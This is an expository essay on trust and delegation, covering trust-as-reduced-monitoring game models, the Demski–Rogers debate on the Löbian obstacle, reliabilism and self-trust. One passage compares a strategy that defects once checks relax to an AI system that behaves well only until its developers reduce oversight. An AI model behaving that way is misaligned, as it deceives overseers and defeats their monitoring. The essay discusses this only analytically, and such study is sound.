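Game theorists have modelled a version of this idea in which they can measure how much agents check on each other. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) and its journal version, *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2026), treat trust as reduced monitoring. Earlier models often equated trust with cooperation, which makes it impossible to ask whether trust causes cooperation.

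In their model, two players meet for an average of 50 rounds, and in each round each of them cooperates or defects. If both cooperate they get 1 each, and if both defect they get 0. Someone who defects against a cooperator gets T, and the cooperator gets S. In the main Prisoner's Dilemma example, T is 2 and S is −1. Finding out whether one's partner really cooperated has a cost, which is 0.25 in many of the comparisons. Five strategies compete:

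- One always cooperates and one always defects. Neither ever checks.
- *Tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, so it has to pay for a check in every round.
- The *trust-based cooperator* starts out as tit-for-tat. Once its partner's cooperative moves outnumber the defections by a set margin (three, in their examples), it cooperates without looking in most rounds and checks with a probability of 25 per cent. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for good.
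- The *trust-based defector* cooperates until its partner would have relaxed, and then always defects.

The payoff formulas show why players can do better if they stop checking every round. Two tit-for-tat players each average 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 a round. Two trust-based cooperators check for three rounds and then in about a quarter of the remaining 47, and each averages about 0.93. When a trust-based defector meets a trust-based cooperator, it defects undetected for about four rounds and averages only about 0.2 over the whole game. If the cooperator checks only 4 per cent of the time, the defector goes undetected for about 21 rounds and averages about 0.9.

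Perret and colleagues then simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn more, with rare random switches, and calculate how much time the population spends on each strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trust-based cooperator is the most common strategy when checks have a moderate cost, and permanent defection is the most common when they have a very high cost. Adding the two trust-based strategies increases cooperation at every cost they studied. In Stag Hunt games, where players mainly need to coordinate and have less reason to defect, the trust-based cooperator is still fairly common but doesn't raise the overall level of cooperation. Strategies that respond to the partner's behaviour help cooperation start in these games, and players who always cooperate then do well without incurring the cost of checks.

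Mistakes make reduced checking more useful. One accidental defection between tit-for-tat players can set off a long run of retaliation, but a trust-based cooperator overlooks any that falls in a round it doesn't check. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trust-based strategies help most when players make mistakes in 2 or 3 per cent of their moves. When players make mistakes, these strategies increase cooperation in the Stag Hunt too. The best amount of checking depends on the game. Cutting the probability of a check from 25 to 4 per cent increases cooperation in the Stag Hunt but reduces it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as one would expect from the 21 rounds of undetected defection. The model is simplified in that players can't adjust how often they check and never regain trust once they lose it.

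This is good evidence that checking less is often beneficial, but weaker evidence that trust consists of checking less. The permanent defector never checks on its partner either, and nobody would say it trusts anyone. Perret and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only strategies that reduce their checks in response to good behaviour. They also propose measuring trust in experiments by how often people decline to pay for a check, and that measure would need a similar restriction.

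To compare reduced checking with willing reliance, we have to know what A could do after a check. Suppose that A watches the gates by camera from another continent and can't intervene. A still relies on B completely, so this is willing reliance with a great deal of checking. Now suppose that A can override B from a hotel room and would catch nine out of ten mistakes in time, at no cost. With L = 99, a mistake now costs 9.9 on average and the threshold for p falls from 0.99 to about 0.91. If A could catch every mistake, A would no longer be relying on B for anything critical, and the two definitions would agree that this isn't trust. They disagree in the opposite direction when A stops checking whether B has locked the tool shed, since there is nothing critical in the shed. (A might also leave B alone at the gates and still wish to retrain B, which would count as distrust if trust meant not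 wanting to change the other agent.)

Perret and colleagues compare the trust-based defector to an AI system that behaves well only until its developers relax their oversight. Their conference paper *Formalising Trust as Reduced Monitoring in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) discusses what the model implies for auditing. *Trust or Check?* (2026) extends the approach to a game between the users of AI systems and the companies that make them. It warns that companies can shift more and more risk onto their users unless policymakers keep the burden of monitoring low. On this approach, less checking is sometimes a bad sign, since users may have stopped only because checks became too burdensome.

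### Ropes, clocks and confidence tricksters

A climber willingly relies on a rope to stay alive, and a traveller willingly relies on an alarm clock to catch the last flight home. If B can be anything, Demski's definition counts both as trust, which most philosophers who follow Baier would call a mistake. Mayer and colleagues exclude ropes and clocks by requiring the trustor to see the other party as acting with volition.

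A theory of delegation has no need to exclude the rope. This is a better reply than adding to the definition that B must be an agent. The present subject assumes that anyway, but the addition looks arbitrary without some reason for excluding the rope. Suppose that A can leave the gates to B, who is devoted to A, or to C, who cares only about the wages, and that A gives each a 97 per cent chance of success. If the task and the stakes are the same, the two choices are worth the same on average. Only B can betray A in Baier's sense, but this gives A no reason to prefer either of them.

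B's motives matter when A estimates p. Some people try harder when they know someone is counting on them, and Nguyen describes a family of theories that make this part of trust itself. If B is like that, B's chance of success may be higher when B knows that A has gone away and left B in charge. But these facts about B affect A's decision by changing p, so the definition doesn't need to include them.

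This reply is right about betrayal, but a copy is still harder to rely on than a clock, because A has to leave decisions to the copy's judgment. This difficulty doesn't depend on the copy's good will. Suppose A installs a clockwork mechanism that sets the gates by a fixed timetable, and has proved that each setting in the timetable will keep the town dry. A naive logical agent can rely on this mechanism because it has its own proof about everything the mechanism will do. It can't rely on its own copy, which will choose settings the agent hasn't yet considered. So under Demski's definition, the naive logical agent trusts the clock but not the copy.

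The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Holton's objection to Baier that a confidence trickster can rely on your good will, say to get you to hand over money, without trusting you. The example is also a problem for Demski's definition, because a trickster who has staked a month's income on your paying up willingly relies on you for something critical to him. You don't know what he is counting on you to do, but that is a weak reason to say he hasn't given you a task, since A could rely on B without telling B what depends on it. It seems better to accept that the trickster trusts you in the limited sense that matters for delegation, though this is not what people normally mean by the word.

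The definition also doesn't specify when A *should* be willing. Mayer and colleagues observe that some people repeatedly trust when most people would agree that trust isn't warranted. One program in the chocolate game ended up accepting every program, including the one that refuses the chocolate, so by Demski's definition it trusts all of them. An agent can therefore meet the definition and still judge very badly whom to rely on, so its designers also need to know what reasons it should have for being willing.

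## Must the trustor believe in the other agent's reasoning?

An agent can rely on B willingly for a bad reason or for no reason at all. An obvious good reason is that B reasons well. A naive logical agent can't use this reason to rely on a copy of itself, because it would have to prove that the copy's reasoning is sound, and Löb's theorem rules out such a proof. In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Rogers argues that the agent doesn't need the proof, because it already assumes that reasoning like its own is sound.

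### An assumption that every reasoner makes

Suppose that A, working alone, has proved in L that opening gate 3 tonight will keep the town dry, and so opens the gate. The proof is only a list of formulas, and nothing in it connects them with a real gate or real water. Rogers calls the missing connection a *semantic map*. It matches each formula of L with something in A's surroundings, starting from the simplest symbols and building up to whole sentences. The map is sound if, under it, the axioms are true and the rules of inference never lead from true formulas to a false one.

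One of Rogers's examples of an unsound map misreads "and" as "or". Let P stand for "gate 1 is open" and Q for "gate 2 is open". The rules of L allow A to infer P from "P and Q", but the map reads that premise as "gate 1 or gate 2 is open". When only gate 2 is open, the misread premise is true and the conclusion is false. A could study L for years without finding the error, because A has followed every rule of L correctly.

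Rogers treats this as a condensed version of David Hume's problem of induction, which is that logic alone gives us no basis for inferring what our actions will cause. People make such inferences anyway, and so does A whenever it opens a gate. Rogers concludes that every agent that acts on its reasoning has a *metalogical belief*, a belief about its logic that isn't a theorem of that logic. In the simplest case, this is the belief that L is sound for the agent's surroundings.

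This belief is about L, regardless of who uses it. If A expects the town to stay dry because there is an L-proof that it will, it makes no difference whether A or B wrote the proof. A can therefore leave the search for proofs to a faster agent and use whatever that agent finds. A can't guarantee that B's proofs are sound, but it relied on its own proofs without that guarantee when it opened the gate.

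Since A can't prove that L is sound, Rogers wants A to test it. A starts out less than certain, looks for failures, and responds to them by changing L, the semantic map or its own confidence. It might also learn that part of its reasoning works only in some situations, for example that its model of the river works for rain but not for melting snow. Demski doubts that such tests can establish much, because semantic maps usually refer to things that an agent can't check, such as the outside world or facts about numbers that no program can compute. An agent can also run only finitely many tests, while the soundness schema has infinitely many entries.

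Rogers gives a good reply to the claim that Löb's theorem stops a logical agent from sensibly acting on its own proofs. But a naive logical agent's trouble is with proofs it hasn't seen, and the metalogical belief helps with those only if the agent can use it when deciding whether to leave the dam.

### Why Rogers keeps soundness out of the axioms

The obvious way to let A use the belief is to add it to L as an axiom, giving a larger system L′. Rogers at first objected that by Löb's theorem L′ would be inconsistent. Demski pointed out that this depends on what the axiom is:

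- "L is sound" is harmless. If L is sound, then so is L′. This is the step that leads from T0 to T1 in the descending chain.
- "L together with this axiom is sound" is almost always fatal. L′ would then prove its own soundness schema, and by Löb's theorem it would prove every sentence whatever.

Rogers accepted the correction. But the harmless axiom isn't enough for A, because A still can't approve its own copy, as in that chain.

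Rogers still had reasons to keep soundness separate. If "A reasons in L" means that A reasons in a stronger system that implies L is sound, then A seems to need a third system that implies the second is sound, and so on forever. Soundness also depends on the semantic map, and L doesn't determine how anyone interprets its symbols. Demski replied that Tarski's work shows how to build a stronger logic that describes the semantic map of a weaker one. This is correct, but the stronger logic can't describe its own map, so the regress remains.

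Rogers also says that if L proves φ, then φ *ought* to be true. Rogers compares this to police dramas in which a rogue detective uses methods that superiors consider invalid, so they don't expect the deductions to be right. Demski thinks that "ought" is only a misleading way to make a prediction here. He also thinks the drama supports his own side, because the superiors would often have reached the same conclusion in the detective's place but can't accept it from outside. A is in the same position as the superiors when it has to approve B in advance.

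Demski's main complaint is that Rogers doesn't explain what A does with the metalogical belief. Rogers wrote that the belief doesn't change A's reasoning. In that case, Demski argues, it makes no difference to what A does. Everything that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proved about the agent still holds, and A still won't leave the dam.

### Aliefs and beliefs

Demski borrowed the philosopher Tamar Gendler's distinction between belief and *alief*, a word she coined for an automatic attitude that can conflict with what a person believes. Someone on a glass walkway above a canyon may believe that she is safe but tremble because she alieves that she isn't.

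In Demski's version, the *aliefs* of a logical agent are the axioms and theorems that inform its actions, and its *beliefs* are those it explicitly endorses. He compares this to the difference between knowing how to ride a bicycle and being able to explain how bicycles stay up. A chess program alieves its rules because they determine its moves, but nothing in it endorses them as the right rules.

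People's aliefs and beliefs about whom to trust can also differ. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a study across several cultures in which people reported trusting moral advice from AI less than moral advice from humans, but changed their judgments by similar amounts in response to either. In Demski's terms, they alieved the AI's advice more than they believed it.

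We can make the distinction between alief and belief exact for a naive logical agent. The agent alieves L if it acts on proofs in L, and believes L if it can prove the soundness schema for L. By Löb's theorem, it never believes the system it alieves. Demski adds the principle that an agent can trust another only if it believes the other's aliefs. It follows that a naive logical agent doesn't trust its copy.

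Rogers accepts the mathematics but rejects this principle. Rogers instead defines trust so that A need only *alieve* B's *beliefs*, provided they are sound.

Rogers uses "belief" and "alief" differently from Demski. For Rogers, an agent's beliefs are what it can prove in L, and its aliefs are those beliefs plus its unstated assumptions about how L applies to the world. If an agent acts on proofs in L, then L contains what Demski calls its aliefs and Rogers calls its beliefs.

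The definition is easy to satisfy on Rogers's usage, where B's beliefs are the sentences that B proves in L. A assumes that L is sound, so A is already committed to all of these sentences. Every agent is likewise committed to what its copy proves.

In Demski's usage, the same words describe something much less useful. Suppose B believes arithmetic, T0. B must then act on a stronger system, such as T1. If A alieves B's beliefs, A acts on T0, which can't prove that T1 is sound. So A can alieve B's beliefs and still be unable to approve B.

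Demski initially thought that Rogers had nearly reversed his definitions, but later apologized for inventing a disagreement. The two usages agree about an agent that explicitly endorses L and acts on a larger system L′, which may be how people relate to Peano Arithmetic. But to find out whether such an agent would rely on another agent like itself, we need to know what it can prove about L′.

Rogers includes the proviso about soundness to deal with disagreements between agents. Suppose B thinks A's model of the river is out of date. B wants to flood the town, so it sends A a proof, based on that model, that opening gate 3 is safe. If the model is correct, the town stays dry and A was right to use the proof. But the proviso makes A's trust depend on something A can't establish. If the model is out of date, A will still rely on its copy's calculations in the same way, and it seems natural to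 say that A trusts its copy but shouldn't. The proviso therefore belongs in a definition of trustworthiness rather than in the definition of trust.

### Three agents at the dam

When Demski pressed for an agent design, Rogers suggested that A and B could both have the larger system L′ but accept only proofs in L. Demski thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the restriction applies only to B, A can approve B, but only because B is a weaker reasoner than A, which Demski compares to giving B a frontal lobotomy. If the restriction also applies to A, A has to approve B using L alone, which is the original problem.

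For example, in a chain of three agents, A might reason in T1, which is arithmetic plus the soundness schema for arithmetic, while B and C reason in arithmetic alone. All three are naive logical agents and can read one another's programs.

A can prove that whatever B proves in arithmetic is true, so A goes on holiday and leaves B in charge of the gates. Halfway through the month, B falls ill and wants to hand over to C. B can see from C's program that C acts only on proofs, but B can't prove in arithmetic that arithmetic is sound, so B has to stay. If A had foreseen the illness, it could have put both B and C on a rota, since it can vouch for both. B can't make the same rota, and it can't even hand the gates back to A, who is the better reasoner.

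The definitions give different answers for this chain. The table uses Demski's meanings for his principle and Rogers's meanings for the replacement.

| Trustor and trustee | Does the trustor believe the trustee's aliefs? (Demski) | Does the trustor alieve the trustee's beliefs? (Rogers) | Will the trustor leave the gates to the trustee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B and C | No | Yes | No |
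| A and a copy of A | No | Yes | No |
| B and A | No | Yes, for A's proofs in arithmetic | No |

For naive logical agents, then, Demski's principle correctly predicts who will leave the gates to whom, and Rogers's definition doesn't. If trust is willing reliance, B doesn't trust C, whatever B assumes about arithmetic. Demski acknowledges that the principle doesn't hold for every design. An agent that uses Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism can approve its copy without proving the full soundness schema for the system they share, though Demski finds such designs odd in other ways.

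One could also use Rogers's idea to give B and C a different rule for handing over, like the one Payor's bot follows in the chocolate game. B could then leave the gates to C without proving that C will succeed. Only the designers would have to assume that arithmetic is sound, which would keep that assumption outside the logic, as Rogers wants. But B would no longer be a naive logical agent. Demski had asked for a change of this kind, and Rogers's essay doesn't supply one.

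Demski also considers a more radical reading of Rogers, in which logic shouldn't govern an agent's actions at all. Some more basic system, perhaps one that learns from rewards, would decide when to use logical reasoning as a tool. He considers this response legitimate but unsatisfying for anyone who hoped to use logic to design the whole agent, because it doesn't explain why logic can't do this.

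### Trusting B's proofs and trusting B to act on them

Rogers replies to the dilemma by arguing that Demski conflates two problems. The first is whether A can trust the proofs that B produces, which is a question about reasoning. The second is whether B will act on those proofs in a way A approves of, which Rogers describes as a very general version of the problem of AI alignment. For example, B might prove that opening gate 3 will keep the town dry, then leave the gate shut out of spite. Rogers sees no reason to think that Löb's theorem bears on the second problem, and worries that the supposed obstacle is keeping researchers from using simple formal agents to study it.

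The two problems are different, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's set-up already excludes the second, since A knows that B acts only on proofs. Rogers makes the same observation to argue that the obstacle concerns only reasoning. But if B's conduct isn't in question and A trusts B's proofs, A has no reason left to stay at home, yet it does. So either A doesn't trust the proofs it hasn't seen, or its trust doesn't affect what it does.

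Rogers concludes that there was never a problem, and compares the argument to the solution of the missing dollar riddle, in which a dollar seems to vanish because the storyteller adds up the wrong amounts. Seeing the mistake in the riddle shows that no dollar is missing, but B is still ill and still at the gates after Rogers's explanation.

One commenter on the essay proposes, as a compromise, surrounding B with a verifier that lets it act only when it has produced a valid proof. Rogers makes the related point that B's reasoning could even be inconsistent as long as the proofs it hands over are valid in L. This wouldn't help a naive logical agent, whose difficulty is with the verifier itself. For an agent with a less strict rule, though, the verifier makes most facts about B's reasoning irrelevant.

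### When does it matter how B found the answer?

Suppose A needs to factor 8051 and B answers that it is 83 × 97. A can check this by subtracting 3 × 83 = 249 from 8300. B may have tried each prime in turn, reaching 83 on the 23rd division, or noticed that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or seen the two numbers in a dream. A doesn't need B to have a good record or need to believe anything about B's reasoning, but A does have to rely on its own multiplication.

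Suppose B recommends opening gate 3 tonight because a storm is coming. If B attaches a calculation of how fast the reservoir will fill, A can check the arithmetic, but not the forecast behind it. A will know by morning whether the town flooded, but that is too late for tonight's decision. Even if the town stays dry, A won't know that B was right, because it might have stayed dry with gate 3 shut. So A has to consider how B reached the recommendation or how well B's earlier recommendations turned out.

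*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) distinguishes two causes of warranted trust in an AI system. *Intrinsic* trust comes from seeing how the system reaches its decisions and finding that this matches one's own idea of good reasoning. *Extrinsic* trust comes from evidence about how the system behaves, such as its results on test cases.

For intrinsic trust, the user needs both an explanation of the system's reasoning and some prior idea of what good reasoning about the task looks like. If A knows nothing about rivers, even a clear account of B's method won't help A judge it. A naive logical agent, by contrast, can read its copy's whole program, and the copy accepts exactly the proofs that the agent would accept itself, so the agent seems to have everything that intrinsic trust needs. It still won't hand over the gates, because it accepts the copy's method but can't prove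 that the method leads only to truths.

A clear explanation can also be misleading. *Beyond transparency* (2025) considers an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. It argues that someone who asks only for transparency would be justified in believing the classification, but someone who asks whether the algorithm is reliable would reject it. Everett and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether making AI systems easier to interpret increases people's trust in them.

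### Is a good record enough?

*Reliabilism* is the view in epistemology that a belief is justified by the reliability of the process that produced it, whether or not the believer understands that process. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply the view to computer simulations too complicated for anyone to follow step by step, and argue that we should trust the results when the simulation is a reliable process. *Beyond transparency* extends this to algorithms in general. It defines a person as justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable.

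If a reliabilist is right about B, A doesn't have to believe in B's reasoning, or even know what it is. A does need some evidence that B is reliable, and the most obvious evidence is B's record. We can calculate how long a record A needs. Suppose A begins by treating every value of p, B's chance of keeping the town dry for a month, as equally likely. Suppose also that all months are alike. After n months without a flood, A's estimate of the chance that the next month will go well is

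(n + 1)/(n + 2)

If a flood brings a loss of L and a dry month brings a gain of 1, A should leave only if this estimate is above L/(1 + L), which requires n > L − 1. If L is a whole number, A therefore needs to see L successful months in a row. That takes 20 months for a loss of 20 and more than eight years for a loss of 99.

This calculation is weak because it assumes that all months are alike. Suppose B either studies the forecast and lowers the reservoir before a storm, or waits until the water reaches a painted mark and then opens the gates. The second rule works unless the river rises faster than the gates can drain it. If no storm that large has come in 99 months, both rules would have kept the town dry every month, so if A began by thinking them equally likely, A should still think so. If the forecast rule always works in such a storm and the painted-mark rule always fails, A's estimate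 that B will cope with one is 50 per cent, the same as before B's first month. A could quickly settle the question by finding out which rule B uses.

A reliabilist can accept this. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a reliable process is one that tends to give true or otherwise adequate outputs *in the relevant circumstances*, and its reliability gives a user only defeasible reasons to act on its outputs, meaning reasons that further information can overturn. News that a great storm is coming would overturn A's reason for relying on B, because B's record covers only ordinary weather. But A then has to know which differences between past and future cases matter, and that depends on how B works. For example, how fast the river rises matters a great deal if B goes by the painted mark, but it matters less than the quality of the forecast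 if B goes by the forecast.

A history of successes and failures is only one of Durán and Formanek's four sources of reliability. The others are checks that the program does what its designers intended and fits the thing it models, tests of whether its results hold when the assumptions change, and expert knowledge. In the dam example, A could run B on simulated storms much larger than any in the record. This might expose the painted mark without A reading B's program, provided that A thought to simulate a river that rises quickly.

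A record also covers only what somebody recorded. It might show that B kept the town dry for 99 months but omit that B did so by sending the water into the next valley. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from trust in its purpose and process. They note that people strongly disapprove of using autonomous weapons in military strikes, even though such weapons could be more efficient than humans. A might likewise object to B's method even if the method were certain to keep the town dry.

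In *The Value of Trust*, Simpson (2023) argues that trust should normally follow the evidence, so that we trust the trustworthy and no one else. He also gives a reason to ask *why* someone has been reliable. Someone who behaves well only because of a threat will stop once they find a way around it, while someone who takes another person's trust as itself a reason to be reliable may stay reliable in a much wider range of situations. If B has been careful for eight years only because of the inspector's morning visits, A can't learn this from the record, and will make a serious mistake if it leaves the gates to B in the month the inspector retires.

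## Must a definition of trust guarantee that an agent trusts itself?

If trust is willing reliance, a naive logical agent doesn't trust itself. Rogers thinks this is enough to reject the definition, writing in the comments on *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* that a definition of trust which "fails to be reflexive is clearly a bad definition". A relation is reflexive when everything stands in that relation to itself, as with "is as tall as".

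Rogers gives two reasons. The first is that Rogers certainly trusts themselves, even with mission-critical tasks, at least where logical reasoning is concerned. The second is that an agent that didn't trust itself would waste a lot of time second-guessing its own actions.

Demski replies that the meaning of "trust" should neither guarantee self-trust nor rule it out. To find out whether an agent trusts itself, we have to look at how it works. Naive logical agents won't rely on their own copies, and Demski takes this as an argument against such agents. He also suspects that, for Rogers, believing something by definition includes believing in the process that led to the belief. Demski thinks this connection, where it exists, has to be a by-product of other things.

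Demski's position that a definition of trust need not guarantee self-trust fits how we treat similar words. Many people don't understand themselves, and we don't conclude that "understand" is misdefined. Trust might be an exception, though, because an agent can't avoid relying on itself as it can avoid relying on strangers.

### What "reflexive" could require

There are at least three demands that someone could be making here:

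- *Guaranteed self-trust*: under the definition, every agent trusts itself, whatever the agent is like.
- *Rational self-trust*: an agent that doesn't trust itself is making a mistake. The definition can still allow for agents that make it.
- *Possible self-trust*: under the definition, at least one capable agent could trust itself.

Taken literally, Rogers's word requires guaranteed self-trust. But the argument about second-guessing can't support that requirement, because it describes what would happen to an agent that didn't trust itself, and if self-trust were guaranteed, there would be no such agents. The argument supports at most rational self-trust. Rogers's definition doesn't guarantee self-trust either, because it includes the condition that the trustee's beliefs are sound. The chess player that has never heard of castling has unsound beliefs about chess, so the definition doesn't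 imply that it trusts itself.

Self-trust is also too easy to guarantee. We can add "or A and B are the same agent" to any definition of trust. If we add it to willing reliance, the naive logical agent trusts itself by definition, but it still won't leave the dam.

Some agents ought to distrust themselves. Suppose A reasons in U, which is Peano Arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent". U is consistent but unsound.

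1. U proves that Peano Arithmetic proves a contradiction, because that is one of its axioms.
2. U also proves that U contains all of Peano Arithmetic. So U proves that U proves a contradiction.
3. Everything follows from a contradiction. So U proves that U proves every sentence, including "dynamiting the dam keeps the town dry".

A has now proved that its own system is unsound. The proof relies on a false axiom, but the conclusion is correct. A definition that forced us to say that A trusts itself would hide the important fact that A has proved its own system unsound.

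Requiring only that an agent can trust itself is much more reasonable, and willing reliance meets that requirement. Rogers is an example, since someone who trusts themselves with mission-critical tasks is relying on themselves in the way Demski describes. An older definition, which is not Demski's, fails. It says that A trusts B if A can formally prove that B's conclusions will be true. By Löb's theorem, no consistent agent that reasons in one fixed system with enough arithmetic can prove this about itself. An inconsistent agent can prove anything, so among agents that know enough arithmetic, only the inconsistent ones would trust themselves. Rogers is right that this is a bad definition of trust.

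### How much second-guessing is too much?

Some second-guessing is worthwhile, which complicates the idea of rational self-trust. Suppose that A gets one calculation in 100 wrong and loses 100 points for each mistake. A can give up 0.5 points to repeat a calculation, which catches 99 mistakes out of 100. If A never checks, it loses an average of 1 point per calculation. If it checks once, it loses an average of 0.51 points, 0.5 for the check and 0.01 from the remaining mistakes. A second check would use another 0.5 points and save less than 0.01, so A should check once and then act.

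This agent would lose almost twice as much if it never doubted its calculations, and it would never open a gate if it wanted a check on every check. Rogers's argument shows that endless second-guessing is irrational, but it doesn't show that a rational agent relies on itself without question.

The naive logical agent doesn't second-guess its actions. Once it has a proof that opening gate 3 will keep the town dry, it opens gate 3. But it won't leave decisions about tomorrow's gates to the proofs it will find tomorrow.

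### Ulysses and the Sirens

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he asks them to let him go. When he hears the song, he asks them to let him go, and they tie him tighter.

If trust is willing reliance, the Ulysses who gives these orders doesn't trust the Ulysses who will hear the song, at least not with the ship. That seems right. If the later Ulysses counts as the same agent, then this definition doesn't guarantee that an agent trusts itself.

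A definition of trust can be reflexive and still leave the Löbian obstacle in place if reflexivity covers only an agent's trust in itself at a single moment, as a defender of guaranteed self-trust could propose. The obstacle concerns successors, including later selves, and an agent has nothing to hand over to itself at the same moment.

The defender could also object that the song changes Ulysses, so the man at the mast isn't an exact copy of the man who gave the orders. Suppose a god makes an exact copy of Ulysses before he hears the song and puts it, untied, in command of a second ship within earshot of the Sirens. Ulysses knows that the copy will steer for the rocks, because he knows that he would. A copy has all of A's weaknesses as well as A's skills, so whether A should rely on it depends on the situations the copy will face.

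And Ulysses is rational to have himself tied up, so a rational agent doesn't always trust its later self. It seems much more plausible that an agent should trust its later self unless, like Ulysses, it has a particular reason to think that the later self will want something else or judge worse.

The naive logical agent doesn't. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's set-up the copy has the same goal as the original, and no song can get an invalid proof past the verifier. The agent stays at home only because of Löb's theorem, which applies however good the copy is. By the qualified version of rational self-trust, this agent is making a mistake. That supports Demski, who wanted to count the failure against the agent's design. (Asking that a rational design tile is one way to turn the same idea into mathematics.)

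### Acting on a proof now and approving one unseen

Ulysses has complete confidence in the reasoning that leads him to plug his crew's ears with wax and have them tie him to the mast, but none in the reasoning he will do an hour later, when he hears the Sirens. Conversely, someone who is furious at midnight and leaves an email until the morning relies on their later judgment rather than their present judgment. So in people, trust in one's present reasoning doesn't imply trust in one's future reasoning, or vice versa.

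A naive logical agent can act on any proof it has already found, and has trouble only with proofs it hasn't seen. Demski adds in the thread that A can trust a later self if it can simulate that self's reasoning concretely, because it won't find any step to reject.

Rogers's remark about second-guessing concerns what an agent does now. To get from this remark to the Löbian obstacle, Rogers must also assume that an agent that accepts each proof as it comes is already committed to accepting all of them in advance. Philosophers of mathematics have argued about this assumption for reasons unrelated to delegation.

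### Does accepting a theory commit us to its soundness?

Most people who accept Peano Arithmetic also accept that it is consistent, although Peano Arithmetic can't prove this. According to the *implicit commitment thesis*, accepting Peano Arithmetic already commits them to its consistency. In the version Brauer sets out in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, anyone who believes a mathematical theory S is committed, whether or not they realize it, to some sentences that S doesn't prove, such as the one stating that S is consistent. Walter Dean formulated the thesis in 2015 and argued against it.

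The logician Solomon Feferman studied what happens when we make such commitments explicit by adding *reflection principles*, statements to the effect that a theory is sound. The soundness schema is the simplest example. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) sets out two stronger ones. *Uniform reflection* has an entry for every formula φ(x):

for every x, if S proves φ(x), then φ(x)

*Global reflection* adds a new word for truth to the language, so that "everything S proves is true" becomes something one can state.

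The difference between the soundness schema and uniform reflection matters in the dam example. Let φ(x) be "the town is dry on day x", and suppose A can show that, for every day, there will be a proof that the town is dry on that day. The soundness schema lets A conclude that the town is dry on any particular day, but not that it is dry every day. Uniform reflection lets A draw that general conclusion, which A needs to know before leaving for good.

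Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai argue in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) that anyone who accepts S is committed to uniform reflection for S. They don't say what implicit commitment is. Instead they place two conditions on it, which are roughly as follows:

- *Invariance*: we don't change our commitments by writing the axioms of a theory differently, if even a very weak theory can see that the new axioms prove the same things.
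- *Reflection*: if we can see that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all among our axioms, we are committed to "φ(x) for every x".

Each condition is modest if we take it alone, since Łełyk and Nicolai can interpret it in a way that reduces it to S. But the two together give uniform reflection. The argument, in outline:

1. For any numbers x and y, consider the sentence "if y encodes a proof of φ(x) in S, then φ(x)".
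2. S proves every one of these sentences. If y does encode such a proof, then S proves φ(x). If y doesn't, S can establish that by checking.
3. We can therefore add all of these sentences to the axioms of S without adding any theorems. By invariance, our commitments stay the same.
4. By reflection, we are now committed to the general statement about every x and every y, which is uniform reflection for S.

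Step 2 corresponds to A reading a finished proof from B and accepting what it proves. Step 4 corresponds to A approving all of B's proofs without having seen any. So the argument contains the move that Rogers needs and the naive logical agent can't make, and it depends on the reflection condition.

One could reject that condition, because being willing to accept each sentence on a list isn't obviously the same as being willing to accept the whole list. If A is 99.9 per cent sure of each of 1,000 independent claims, it should be only about 37 per cent sure that they are all true. Brauer's argument for the thesis relies on mathematical certainty, which would help because A would then have no small doubts to add up.

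Dean's objection is different. He argues that some theories are *epistemically stable*, meaning that someone can have a good reason for accepting the theory that isn't a reason for accepting anything stronger. William Tait's finitism is the usual example. On Tait's view, Primitive Recursive Arithmetic, a system weaker than Peano Arithmetic, captures all the reasoning about numbers that doesn't presuppose infinite collections. Someone might accept the system for that reason alone. Their reason doesn't support the statement that the system is sound, because that statement goes beyond the system. If the implicit commitment thesis is true, they are committed to the statement anyway, which makes their seemingly coherent position incoherent.

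Brauer replies that a suitable formulation of the thesis avoids Dean's difficulty. In *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, Nicolai and Piazza try to keep both the thesis and the finitist's position. They divide our commitments into a fixed part, which anyone who accepts S takes on, and a variable part, which depends on why they accept it. The fixed part includes minimal claims, such as the claim that the axioms of S are true. Reflection principles may or may not belong to the variable part.

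This seems the most useful answer for A. If A accepts its system because it believes the axioms describe numbers and rivers correctly and the rules preserve truth, that reason covers every proof in the system, including the ones its copy will find next week. Refusing those proofs would conflict with A's reason for accepting the system, even if it involved no logical contradiction. But if A accepts the system only because the few hundred short proofs it has acted on have all turned out well, that reason may not extend to a proof of ten million lines from a much faster successor. A could then sensibly act on its own short proofs and still hesitate to act on the successor's.

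Accepting the thesis wouldn't let A prove itself sound. If A adds uniform reflection for S to S, it gets a stronger theory, and the same thesis commits it to the soundness of that theory too. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* describes a hierarchy of reflection principles, built in Feferman's manner, that stops producing new theorems at an infinite stage called Γ₀. An agent that acted on everything up to that stage still couldn't prove that all of it was sound, by Gödel's second theorem, so its trust in the whole hierarchy would have to come from something other than a proof inside it.

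The thesis therefore supports the claim that self-trust is rational, but only for agents whose reasons for accepting their system extend to proofs they haven't seen. It can't show that self-trust is guaranteed, because an agent can be committed to something without believing it. A student who accepts the axioms of geometry is committed to Pythagoras' theorem but may doubt it until someone shows them the proof.

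### How the exchange ended

Rogers told Demski that a more formal presentation was in progress and would appear in another post. Demski later asked whether it had appeared. Rogers had seven posts listed on LessWrong in May 2026, and none is recognisably that presentation. Of the six that came after the essay, five belong to a project on what it means for an agent to be directed at a goal, and the other is a final project for a course on AI safety. Rogers may have published the formal presentation elsewhere.

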